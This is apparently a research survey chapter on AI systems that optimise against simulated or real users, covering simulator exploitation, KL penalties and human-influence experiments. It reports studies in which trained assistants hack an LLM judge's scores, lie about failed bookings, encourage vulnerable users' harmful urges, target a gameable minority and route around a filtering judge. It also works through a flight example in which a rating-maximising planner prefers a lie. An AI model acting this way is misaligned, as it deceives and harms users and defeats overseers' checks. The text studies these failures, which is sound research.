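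Phan and colleagues trained one agent with their user simulator, MIMESIS, and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, in eight task environments. They then tested both agents with nine user models that had not been used in training, and the MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine. This is good evidence that it had learned less behavior specific to one simulator. However, the nine users were also language models, so the comparison would not reveal a weakness they all shared. MIMESIS itself is based on conversations written by people, who also explained why they wrote each message.

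An optimiser can also exploit the scoring rule instead of the simulated person. In the ODYSSIM project, Zhou and colleagues trained models to play people in social situations, with a language model judging each conversation on several points, including the relationship between the characters. The trained model began to insert statements into the dialogue that the relationship score should be perfect. Using a detector to penalise these statements during training cut their frequency from 20–25% of cases to almost none. The final figure counts only statements the detector recognised, which are the ones the model was trained to avoid.

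In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for each mistake, and the model began giving replies such as "I'm fine", which leave little room for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by changing the scoring and rewarding replies of human-like length. No real people took part in these tests. The models were meant to serve as user simulators, so an exploit they kept from training could become an error in the simulated person that a later planner searches against.

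Training on simulated people can also produce an assistant that works well with real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a simulation-trained assistant with 76 people, who had to describe a reference image and answer the assistant's questions about it. The results resembled the reference images more closely than those of the untrained assistant. People also answered fewer questions, 2.8 per round against 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The measure of success was similarity to the reference image, which the assistant could not increase by pleasing the user. People also mainly had to give facts about a picture in front of them, and a simulator can probably produce realistic answers of that kind.

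### Varying the simulated users

One remedy is to plan against many different simulated people, so that a phrase that happens to work on one has little effect on the average result. LOGIGEN's higher temperature is the simplest version. A developer can also give the simulator different personalities or use several language models. The remedy assumes that real people fall within the range of variation and that the simulators do not share a flaw.

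Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing simulator a random description for each conversation, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers, and started every conversation with a real user's opening message. On a benchmark built from real conversations and scored by language models, the assistant trained this way beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, up from 55.4% with the plain role-player. Training against the simulator fitted to human messages raised this to 68.4%. A simulator told to be impatient is still the same model and probably keeps many of the same tendencies. Using a larger model to play the same roles brought no significant gain.

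Harder simulated users don't automatically produce better agents either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid a random 20% or 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies, so the agent had to cope with missing information. In tests that also used only simulated customers, agents trained on these incomplete replies did not handle them better than agents trained on full replies by more than the variation between runs. On one benchmark, they did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons, and their average score across all 24 was 7.2 points lower. The training helped only when the researchers also changed the learning method so that the agent wrote down what it still needed and received credit for individual steps.

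Changing the simulator is a more reliable way to detect the problem than to fix it. If a plan scores well with one simulator and badly with another, at least one of the scores is wrong, and the developer can find this out without testing the plan on people. A plan that scores well with both may still fail with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, a 20-point improvement with the first simulator fell to 12 points with the second, and people showed no detectable improvement.

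### Several simulators and a pessimistic score

A planner with several simulators can be more cautious by penalizing messages the simulators disagree about. It might rank messages by the lowest score any simulator gives, or by the average score minus some multiple of the spread. The planner would then reject the odd phrase in the fitness example if even one simulator predicted the woman's real confusion.

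This works better when the simulators don't make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three simulators badly overrates one message in a thousand, and that their mistakes are independent. All three will overrate the same message only once in a billion messages, and using the lowest score catches the messages that only one or two of them overrate. Independence also helps with ordinary errors. In the earlier example with 100 messages, averaging five simulators with independent normal errors raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.29. If half of the variance of each simulator's error is common to all of them, the true value rises only to 1.98, and adding more simulators cannot raise it above 2.05.

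Leading language models seem to share errors about people. Phan and colleagues tested one assistant on customer-service tasks and report that it succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading models played the user. The size of the gap is uncertain because the User-Sim Index study found the same 63.6% for an older assistant, and the two figures may come from the same data. But the three models agreed closely, so a planner that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them. Two models trained only to continue text, and not as assistants, underestimated the success rate by about 15 points, so a group containing both kinds of model would have disagreed.

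Pessimistic scoring can still select messages that work only on simulated people. The planner maximises the lowest score given by any simulator, so its search favours messages that all the simulators overrate. These are much rarer than messages that one simulator overrates, but a large enough search may find them. Pessimistic scoring also marks down good messages that are unusual, because the simulators' scores will also differ on those.

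Dragan recommends similar caution about the scoring rule. A system should keep track of many rules that fit the human feedback instead of settling on one. If the data show only that a few emojis are good, some of these rules will penalize using many, so the system has reason not to use them freely. She adds that this does not help when the feedback is consistently wrong in one direction, because every rule that fits it will contain the same mistake.

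### Retraining the simulator on human data

Collecting more human conversations and fitting the simulator to them reduces the errors directly. This remedy has the strongest evidence, including Suh and colleagues' test with people, in which only training against a simulator fitted to real users' messages produced a clear gain. On their benchmark, enlarging that simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%, while enlarging the role-players made little difference. Phan and colleagues found that simulators trained for the purpose misjudged the difficulty of customer-service tasks by at most 10.3 percentage points, compared with at least 14.9 for general-purpose models.

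The method assumes that the human data cover the messages the planner will choose, but an exploit is often a message that nobody has ever sent. A simulator can therefore become much more accurate on ordinary conversation and still make the rare errors that most affect the planner's search.

A developer can respond by letting the planner choose messages, showing them to people, adding the responses to the simulator's training data and planning again. Suh and colleagues suggest repeated retraining because a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes. They also propose branching short simulations off real conversations, so that errors have fewer turns to build up. Each round of retraining corrects mistakes that the last search found, but the next search selects for those that remain. Retraining works well if the simulator has a limited number of serious faults, or if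 correcting one also corrects others like it. It is expensive, and some people have to receive the bad messages before the simulator can be corrected.

### Penalties for straying from human-like behaviour

Developers can also restrict the planner to messages that a person might plausibly send, where the simulator has seen similar examples. The usual method is to choose a base policy π₀, such as a language model trained to imitate human replies, and to maximise

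E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained, which gives the probability of sending each message, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the messages that π sends. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π more often sends messages that π₀ would rarely send.

Limiting this divergence is similar to limiting search. If a planner draws n messages from π₀ and sends the one with the highest simulated score, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 messages and 8.2 for 10,000. When the errors are heavy-tailed, stopping early helps because the true value falls from 0.7 at 100 messages to 0.16 at 10,000, as the earlier table shows.

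The penalty is much less reliable when a policy can gain a lot by exploiting the simulator only occasionally. Suppose that the errors are heavy-tailed, as in the table, and that the policy imitates π₀ except for one message in 200, which it picks from those that the simulator overrates by more than 1,000 points. This raises the average simulated score by more than 5 points with a divergence of only about 0.07, while the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high simulated score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while being no more useful than π₀. They do not claim that training will find such a policy, and think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, weakening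 the penalty enough makes the policy's true value arbitrarily high.

The method also assumes that π₀ represents human behaviour well, including in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), argue that the penalty becomes unreliable for a capable agent when π₀ is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that is uncertain what the person would do in a strange situation has to give some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones. An agent that brings about such a situation can then behave badly while diverging little from π₀. They propose a stricter principle, under which the agent avoids anything the trusted person might not do.

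A stricter limit of either kind also rules out good messages that nobody has thought of, and finding those is one of the main reasons to search. It still allows flattery, guilt and false reassurance, because people use them on each other often enough that a human-like policy will too.

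## Plans that work because real people can be influenced

Flattery, guilt and false reassurance get good responses from real people, so a planner can choose them without any error in its simulator. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. People respond well to some kinds of influence that they would object to if they understood what was going on.
2. An accurate user simulator predicts these responses.
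3. A planner picks the action with the best predicted response, so it picks such influence whenever nothing else scores higher.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, but the argument depends only on clear cases, such as a customer who buys a watch case because of a false claim that it is made of silicone. The third premise follows from what a planner is, but it leaves open how often objectionable influence scores best, which probably varies a lot between uses. For example, people who wrote documents with CollabLLM were more satisfied, and nothing suggests that the assistant tricked them.

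### Why accuracy does not remove the incentive

Better simulation makes the second premise more secure. In the fitness example, the false reassurance scored 3 out of 10 by the woman's original goals, but it received an 8 because it lowered those goals. Suppose a simulator captures only a fraction k of this 5-point effect. It then scores the reassurance at 3 + 5k, compared with 6 for the honest plan. Leaving aside the odd phrase, the planner switches from the honest plan to the reassurance when k rises above 0.6. A simulator that treats people's goals as nearly fixed therefore protects the woman by accident, and correcting this flaw removes the protection. The flaw is realistic, since GPT-4o underestimated how much people's beliefs would change in the PUPPET study.

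The same point holds for a whole set of messages. In the previous section's formula, U = V + X, the true value V has two parts of its own:

U = W + M + X,

where W is the score people would give if the message had not misled them or changed their standards, and M is what that influence adds. A more accurate simulator shrinks the error X and leaves M alone. If all three parts are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 100 messages owes about 1.45 points to each. With a perfect simulator, W and M contribute about 1.77 points each. The person gets a better message on average, and the planner also relies more on influence. Where the two conflict, as they do for the fitness coach, the person can end up worse off than with a cruder simulator.

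An accurate simulator would also predict how angry people become when they discover that a program has misled them. This lowers a misleading plan's score if the score covers the period in which they find out. A plan can still score well by influencing people in ways they never notice, or by changing them so that they no longer mind.

### Steering choices in simple games

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that optimised actions on a model of people and then tested them on real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this with three games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. For each game, they trained a small neural network on records of people playing under ordinary conditions to predict a player's next move. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this network towards a chosen behaviour. Finally, the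 adversary played against new people recruited online.

In the first game, players repeatedly choose one of two squares and see whether it gives a reward. The adversary sets the rewards before each choice to make players prefer a target square. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it cannot simply reward the target more often. The network, fitted to data from 484 people, chose the target square 76.4% of the time. The 157 new players chose it 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary achieved this mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players never saw most of those rewards.

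In the second game, people see 350 shapes. They press the space bar for a common shape, which appears 90% of the time, and don't press it for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. Even so, the 139 people who saw its ordering made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to press the bar by mistake, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert to them.

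In the third game, which is about trust, the player receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can hand any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters triple this amount, and the adversary decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and tested it on 209 people. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. It was generous in the early rounds, which persuaded people to hand over more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, when the player's reaction could no longer affect its score. A planner that takes future anger into account may likewise treat people well only while their reactions can still affect its results.

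The same method was also used for a kinder purpose. A second adversary, designed to equalise the two players' earnings, played with 155 people and left a smaller gap than either the selfish adversary or the random partner. The two adversaries used the same model of human trust and differed only in their scoring rule.

The games were for very small sums, and the players had no reason to suspect that anyone was steering them. In the first and third games, the adversaries did somewhat worse with people than with the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants may partly explain this. They also warn that an adversary can push its model of people into situations the data never covered, and they kept their networks small partly to limit this problem.

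Their study also measures how much a good model of people matters. They trained another adversary for the two-square game on a simple learning algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each square gives. The algorithm chose the favoured square 73.4% of the time, nearly as often as the network fitted to people did against the adversary trained on it. When the new adversary played against that network, however, the network chose the favoured square only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the network therefore moved its choices about three times as far from an even split (26 points against 8).

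Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, organised a competition around this kind of game. Academic teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices as strongly as possible, some using quantitative models of choice and others using general psychological principles. Dan and colleagues found that the quantitative models worked best. They also propose judging the accuracy of theories of human choice by how well schedules designed with them bias people's choices.

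*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition entry that rewarded the favoured choice at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and suspended the pattern when people chose the other side. The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people, but the two papers give conflicting accounts of which entry did best, so it remains unsettled whether a fitted model beats a good psychological idea. Both approaches worked by correctly anticipating how people would respond, which is all the second premise requires.

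### Cars that plan around other drivers

Some engineers build influence into a planner on purpose. Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, which made them timid and hard for other drivers to read. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that plans with the other driver's reaction to its own movements:

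a* = argmaxₐ R(a, h*(a)), where h*(a) = argmaxₕ R_H(a, h).

R_H is the driver's scoring rule, which a program infers from recorded driving, and h*(*a*) is what a driver with this rule would do in response to the car's action *a*. R is the car's own scoring rule, and it depends on both *a* and the driver's response because the car's progress counts too.

The planner found several ways to influence drivers that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. A user study suggested that real drivers react as intended. The model of the driver was simple. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to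 other cars. A planner may therefore need to predict only a few human reactions accurately to exploit them.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car acts to learn about the other driver. For example, it might edge forward at a junction to find out whether that driver will let it through. This car was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

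Sadigh presents this influence as a contribution to safety and smooth traffic, and considerate drivers already do much of it. Most people would be glad if a car backed up to let them pass. They might feel differently about a car that cuts in to slow them down, but the formula has no term for their feelings. It includes their reaction only through its effect on R, so the planner selects courtesy or obstruction depending on which helps the car more.

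### Political messages chosen for their predicted effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the method to beliefs, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. The study measured the effect as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

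In some of the conversations, the persuader was the simplest kind of planner. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This score directly forecasts a change in θ, the human state.

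Choosing replies using these forecasts made the models more persuasive to real people. With two open Llama models, the effect increased by 2.32 points. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models such as GPT-4.5 gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the planner has less to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

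Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also made the Llama models less truthful. The share of their factual claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 points. The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made replies persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

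The total number of claims mattered a great deal. People moved further when the model packed the conversation with facts and evidence, and the planner's choices added about one claim per conversation. The conditions that produced the most claims also tended to have a larger share of false ones. A planner can therefore become less truthful even when falsehood gains it nothing, because its score doesn't penalize false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

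Whether people would reject this influence depends on the reply. Someone persuaded by several true and relevant facts has little to complain about, but they would presumably object to being persuaded by false claims. The planner sends whichever reply has the best forecast outcome. The participants were paid and talked for nine minutes on average, and many people would not discuss politics with a chatbot for that long in ordinary life.

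### Moloch's Bargain

None of these planners used a language model to play the person. El and Zou (2025) did so in *Moloch's Bargain*, then looked for harmful side effects. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing each of 20 different people. Many of these people were fictional, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

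El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred. The second also trained it to predict their comments on both messages. For each task, GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for several kinds of harmful content. In the table, the win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

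| Task | Model and training | Win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections, social media) | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91 → 1.43 | not tested |
| Sales | Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91 → 1.27 | not tested |
| Sales | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28 → 2.41 | not tested |
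| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28 → 2.60 | not tested |
| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70 → 6.97 | 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections | Qwen, choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70 → 7.23 | 26.69 → 29.87 |
| Elections | Llama, choices only | 54.2% | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, choices only | 55.4% | 1.66 → 3.97 | 1.60 → 1.69 |
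| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66 → 4.79 | 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media | Llama, choices only | 52.8% | 7.78 → 6.64 | 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78 → 5.53 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but two of the three best-known sets of figures from the study combine results from different training runs. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from Llama trained on choices only, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from Llama trained on choices and comments. For elections, the abstract combines a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language for Qwen, whose own gain in votes in that run was 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one run, in which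 engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

The percentages are also large partly because the starting rates are low. The 188.6% rise took disinformation from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is a real change. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four more pitches in 1,024 and may not be a real change. The checker examined the messages three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the other round.

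Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, even though the simulated audience preferred them. El and Zou give no explanation. With comments included in the training, the two models ended up fairly close together, at 4.79% for Qwen, which had started lower, and 5.53% for Llama, which had started higher. The audience may have favoured a style of post that contains invented numbers at about that rate, which would make Qwen less accurate and Llama more accurate.

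The checks are crude. The disinformation check flags any number in a message that was not in the source, even if it is accurate. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article's figure was at least 78. The populism check searches for phrases such as "take back", which many human candidates use.

El and Zou repeated the study with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in popularity were about as large or larger, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The result for Llama's sales pitches was clearer than with the first audience. Misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training on choices and comments, and every check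 after training found more of it than any check before training.

The study gives good evidence that training for popularity can increase harmful content, and weaker evidence that the harmful content makes the messages popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but barely more popular. But the simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the original product description, so they couldn't catch false claims, such as a silicone watch case that a model had invented.

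### The human test of the sales pitches

El and Zou also tried some of the sales pitches on people. They paired pitches for 49 products from the Llama model trained on choices and comments with pitches from the untrained model, and asked which description would make people more likely to buy. After excluding two participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% it had achieved with simulated customers.

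Chance is an unlikely explanation, though the reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates how certain this is. The calculation assumes that all 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 24 of them and each pair of pitches came up about 19 times. People also only said which product they would buy, and didn't spend any money.

The test shows that the pitches' persuasiveness carried over to people, but not that deception caused it. The checker flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches, so a typical set of 49 would contain about one. Even if every participant had chosen that pitch, it would account for only about 10 of the 57 choices by which the trained model beat an even split. Most of the advantage must have come from pitches that the checker did not flag. Some of these may have been misleading in ways it missed, for instance by praising unspecified "high-quality materials", and others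 may just have been better written. El and Zou could test whether deception mattered by removing the invented details from the pitches and seeing whether people still prefer them.

### Checking the prediction on real people

Simulator exploitation and real influence both produce high simulated scores, so a developer can tell them apart only by checking whether real people respond as predicted. The developer randomly assigns people to receive either the planner's message or an ordinary one, measures the response the simulator predicted, and compares the difference between the two groups with the predicted difference.

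In the sales test, almost all of the predicted effect appeared. In the game with two squares, people were predicted to shift 26 points from an even split, and they shifted 20. The gain that Suh and colleagues' assistant made with a role-playing simulator did not appear with people. For many plans, probably only part of the predicted effect will appear. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes computed to make image-recognition programs misclassify a picture also affect what people see, but much less than they affect the programs. A plan that partly works on people similarly exploits errors in the model while also influencing people.

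The test needs a fair number of people when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference of 56% from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 540 independent choices. The test also exposes participants to the influence being studied, and the effect may last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained a month after people talked with an unmodified GPT-4o.

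If a person doesn't respond as predicted, the developer knows that the simulator was wrong and can try to correct it. But a correct prediction doesn't show whether the message was helpful or manipulative. In the fitness example, the honest plan and the false reassurance both produce the predicted response.

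## Seeking the predicted approval of users and overseers

The fitness coach picked its message by predicting how the woman would rate it, so its target was her judgement of its own work. Many AI systems have this kind of target. Developers often cannot write down what a good answer is, but for any task they can ask people whether they liked the answer. These people may be users who click a thumbs-up, or overseers such as paid raters and engineers who review what the system did.

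A planner that seeks approval gains from influencing how people see its work on any task, while one that seeks donations gains only from influencing people about donating. People can rate only what they know about, and an assistant often writes the only account of what it did. Hiding a failure can therefore raise the assistant's rating as much as fixing it would, and is usually easier.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight while the booking system is down. The disappointed user would rate an honest report 3 out of 10. They would rate a false confirmation 9, or 1 if they have found out by the time they rate it. If q is the probability that they find out in time, the lie's average rating is 9(1 − q) + q = 9 − 8q, which is higher than 3 whenever q is below 0.75. In that range, a planner that maximizes the predicted rating would choose the lie even if its simulator predicted every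 rating correctly. The planner can also raise the lie's expected rating by lowering q, for example by leaving the error out of its records.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with simulated users. They imitated a developer who keeps retraining an assistant on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Their method was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits such data because it needs only replies labelled good or bad. Many other methods need a choice between two replies to the same message. Each round had four steps:

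1. The current assistant talks with simulated users, starting from situations that another language model wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest scores count as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs-down.
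4. KTO makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The same model played the users in three of the four environments. In the fourth, action-advice, GPT-4o-mini played the users because Llama's simulated users were not realistic enough.

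| Environment | Situation | What the simulated user rates highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | Support for acting on it | To encourage the urge |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant sees | Anything but news of the error | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
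| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after they have tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

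In the booking environment, the assistant learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error. It said that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user would probably discover the lies when trying to travel, but the ratings came before that.

Action-advice works less directly. After the assistant's reply, a language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program randomly decides whether they do based on that estimate. Users who go ahead enjoy it and give better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant therefore gains by changing what users do, and it learned to do so even though nobody had rated the persuasion itself highly.

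### Targeting a small minority of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, so they divided its users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The other users seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly.

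This follows from how the average score adds up. If p is the share of gameable users, and the assistant can give one reply *a*_g to them and another reply *a*_n to everyone else, the average score is

p · R_g(*a*_g) + (1 − p) · R_n(*a*_n),

where R_g and R_n are the ratings the two groups give. The assistant can maximise each term separately, so the harmful reply is best for gameable users however few there are. A small p only means fewer training examples. If the assistant could not tell the groups apart, a harmful reply that gained G points with one group and lost L with the other would pay only if pG > (1 − p)L. At p = 0.02, the gain would have to be 49 times the loss.

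The assistant could use almost any clue to identify gameable users. In one follow-up, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, their descriptions differed only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original descriptions. Williams and colleagues suggest this was because the original descriptions called some users gullible, which made the safety-trained model more careful. When both groups had identical descriptions, the assistant had to work out who was gameable from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

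Such behaviour is hard to find with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users to please them. Assistants trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model, and those trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it.

In private notes written before answering, a trained assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had never rewarded those notes. A reviewer reading them would have seen a sincere-looking argument for bad advice and only rarely an admission of harmful aims.

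### Safety data and a judge that removes bad examples

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into every round of training. In therapy-talk, this reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the assistant's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy worked.

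The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. Different versions used a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, or the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Using the judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

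Training favoured harmful behaviour that the judge failed to recognise. In the booking environment, the judge stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge let through and users are much less likely to discover. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

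### Whether the feedback was rigged

One objection is that the assistant's bad behaviour is unsurprising because the simulated users were built to reward it. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who tried something harmful enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic. They say their experiments were meant to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings and do not measure how often it would.

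They also argue that, given the 2% result, the simulated feedback needs to be realistic for only a few users. Some users like having their biases confirmed, some rate a reply before its harmful effects appear, some cannot see what the assistant did, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. Testing the idea on real people would have meant repeatedly deploying harmful assistants to vulnerable users, so they cite instead a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead the people evaluating them.

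The reply is convincing for booking-assistance, because no user can see the failed tool call and most would be pleased to hear they had a ticket. It is weaker for therapy-talk, where the experiment depends on vulnerable users revealing themselves in what they write and on enough of their ratings reaching the training data. The experiment shows that a small minority can be enough under those conditions, but how often real services meet those conditions has to be measured.

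Paid raters are harder to target than users. A rater usually judges a conversation between the assistant and someone else, so the assistant has no clues about that rater's particular weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as having too little time to check a long answer.

### A simulated user's satisfaction as the reward

Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings in place of real ones. By 2026, researchers were also proposing simulated ratings as a practical way to train assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology built a simulator that writes a private assessment before each of the user's messages. The assessment contains a thought about the last reply, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a rating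 from 1 to 5. They then train the assistant to maximise its average rating over the conversation.

The simulator learned from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. These contained no user ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each conversation and estimated how the user would have rated it. Naous and colleagues then tested the simulator on 909 conversations from another dataset in which people had rated the assistant themselves. The simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ones, depending on its size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary language models told to play a user. Both leave most of the variation in human satisfaction unexplained.

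On a benchmark of 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of requirements, a small assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements, up from 28.8% before training. Using ratings from a separate judge model gave practically the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice the computation. With ratings from an untrained simulator, the assistant still reached 40.5%. Another language model applied the checklists, and no people tested the assistant.

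These results suggest that seeking a simulated user's approval can make an assistant more useful when most of its work is visible in its answer. However, Naous and colleagues told Gemini to base its estimates only on things a user could notice, not on knowledge the user would lack. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it also leaves that user with no reason to mark down a false claim that a booking went through. The benchmark could not reveal this problem because it tested written answers, not actions that the assistant could misreport.

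### Real users' hearts and thumbs

Companies can also train chatbots on the approval of real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a message with a heart. They trained a language model on a million real messages to predict which ones would receive hearts, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a new version of the chatbot. The predicted score is simulated, but it is based on real users' behaviour, and the company tested the new version on real users.

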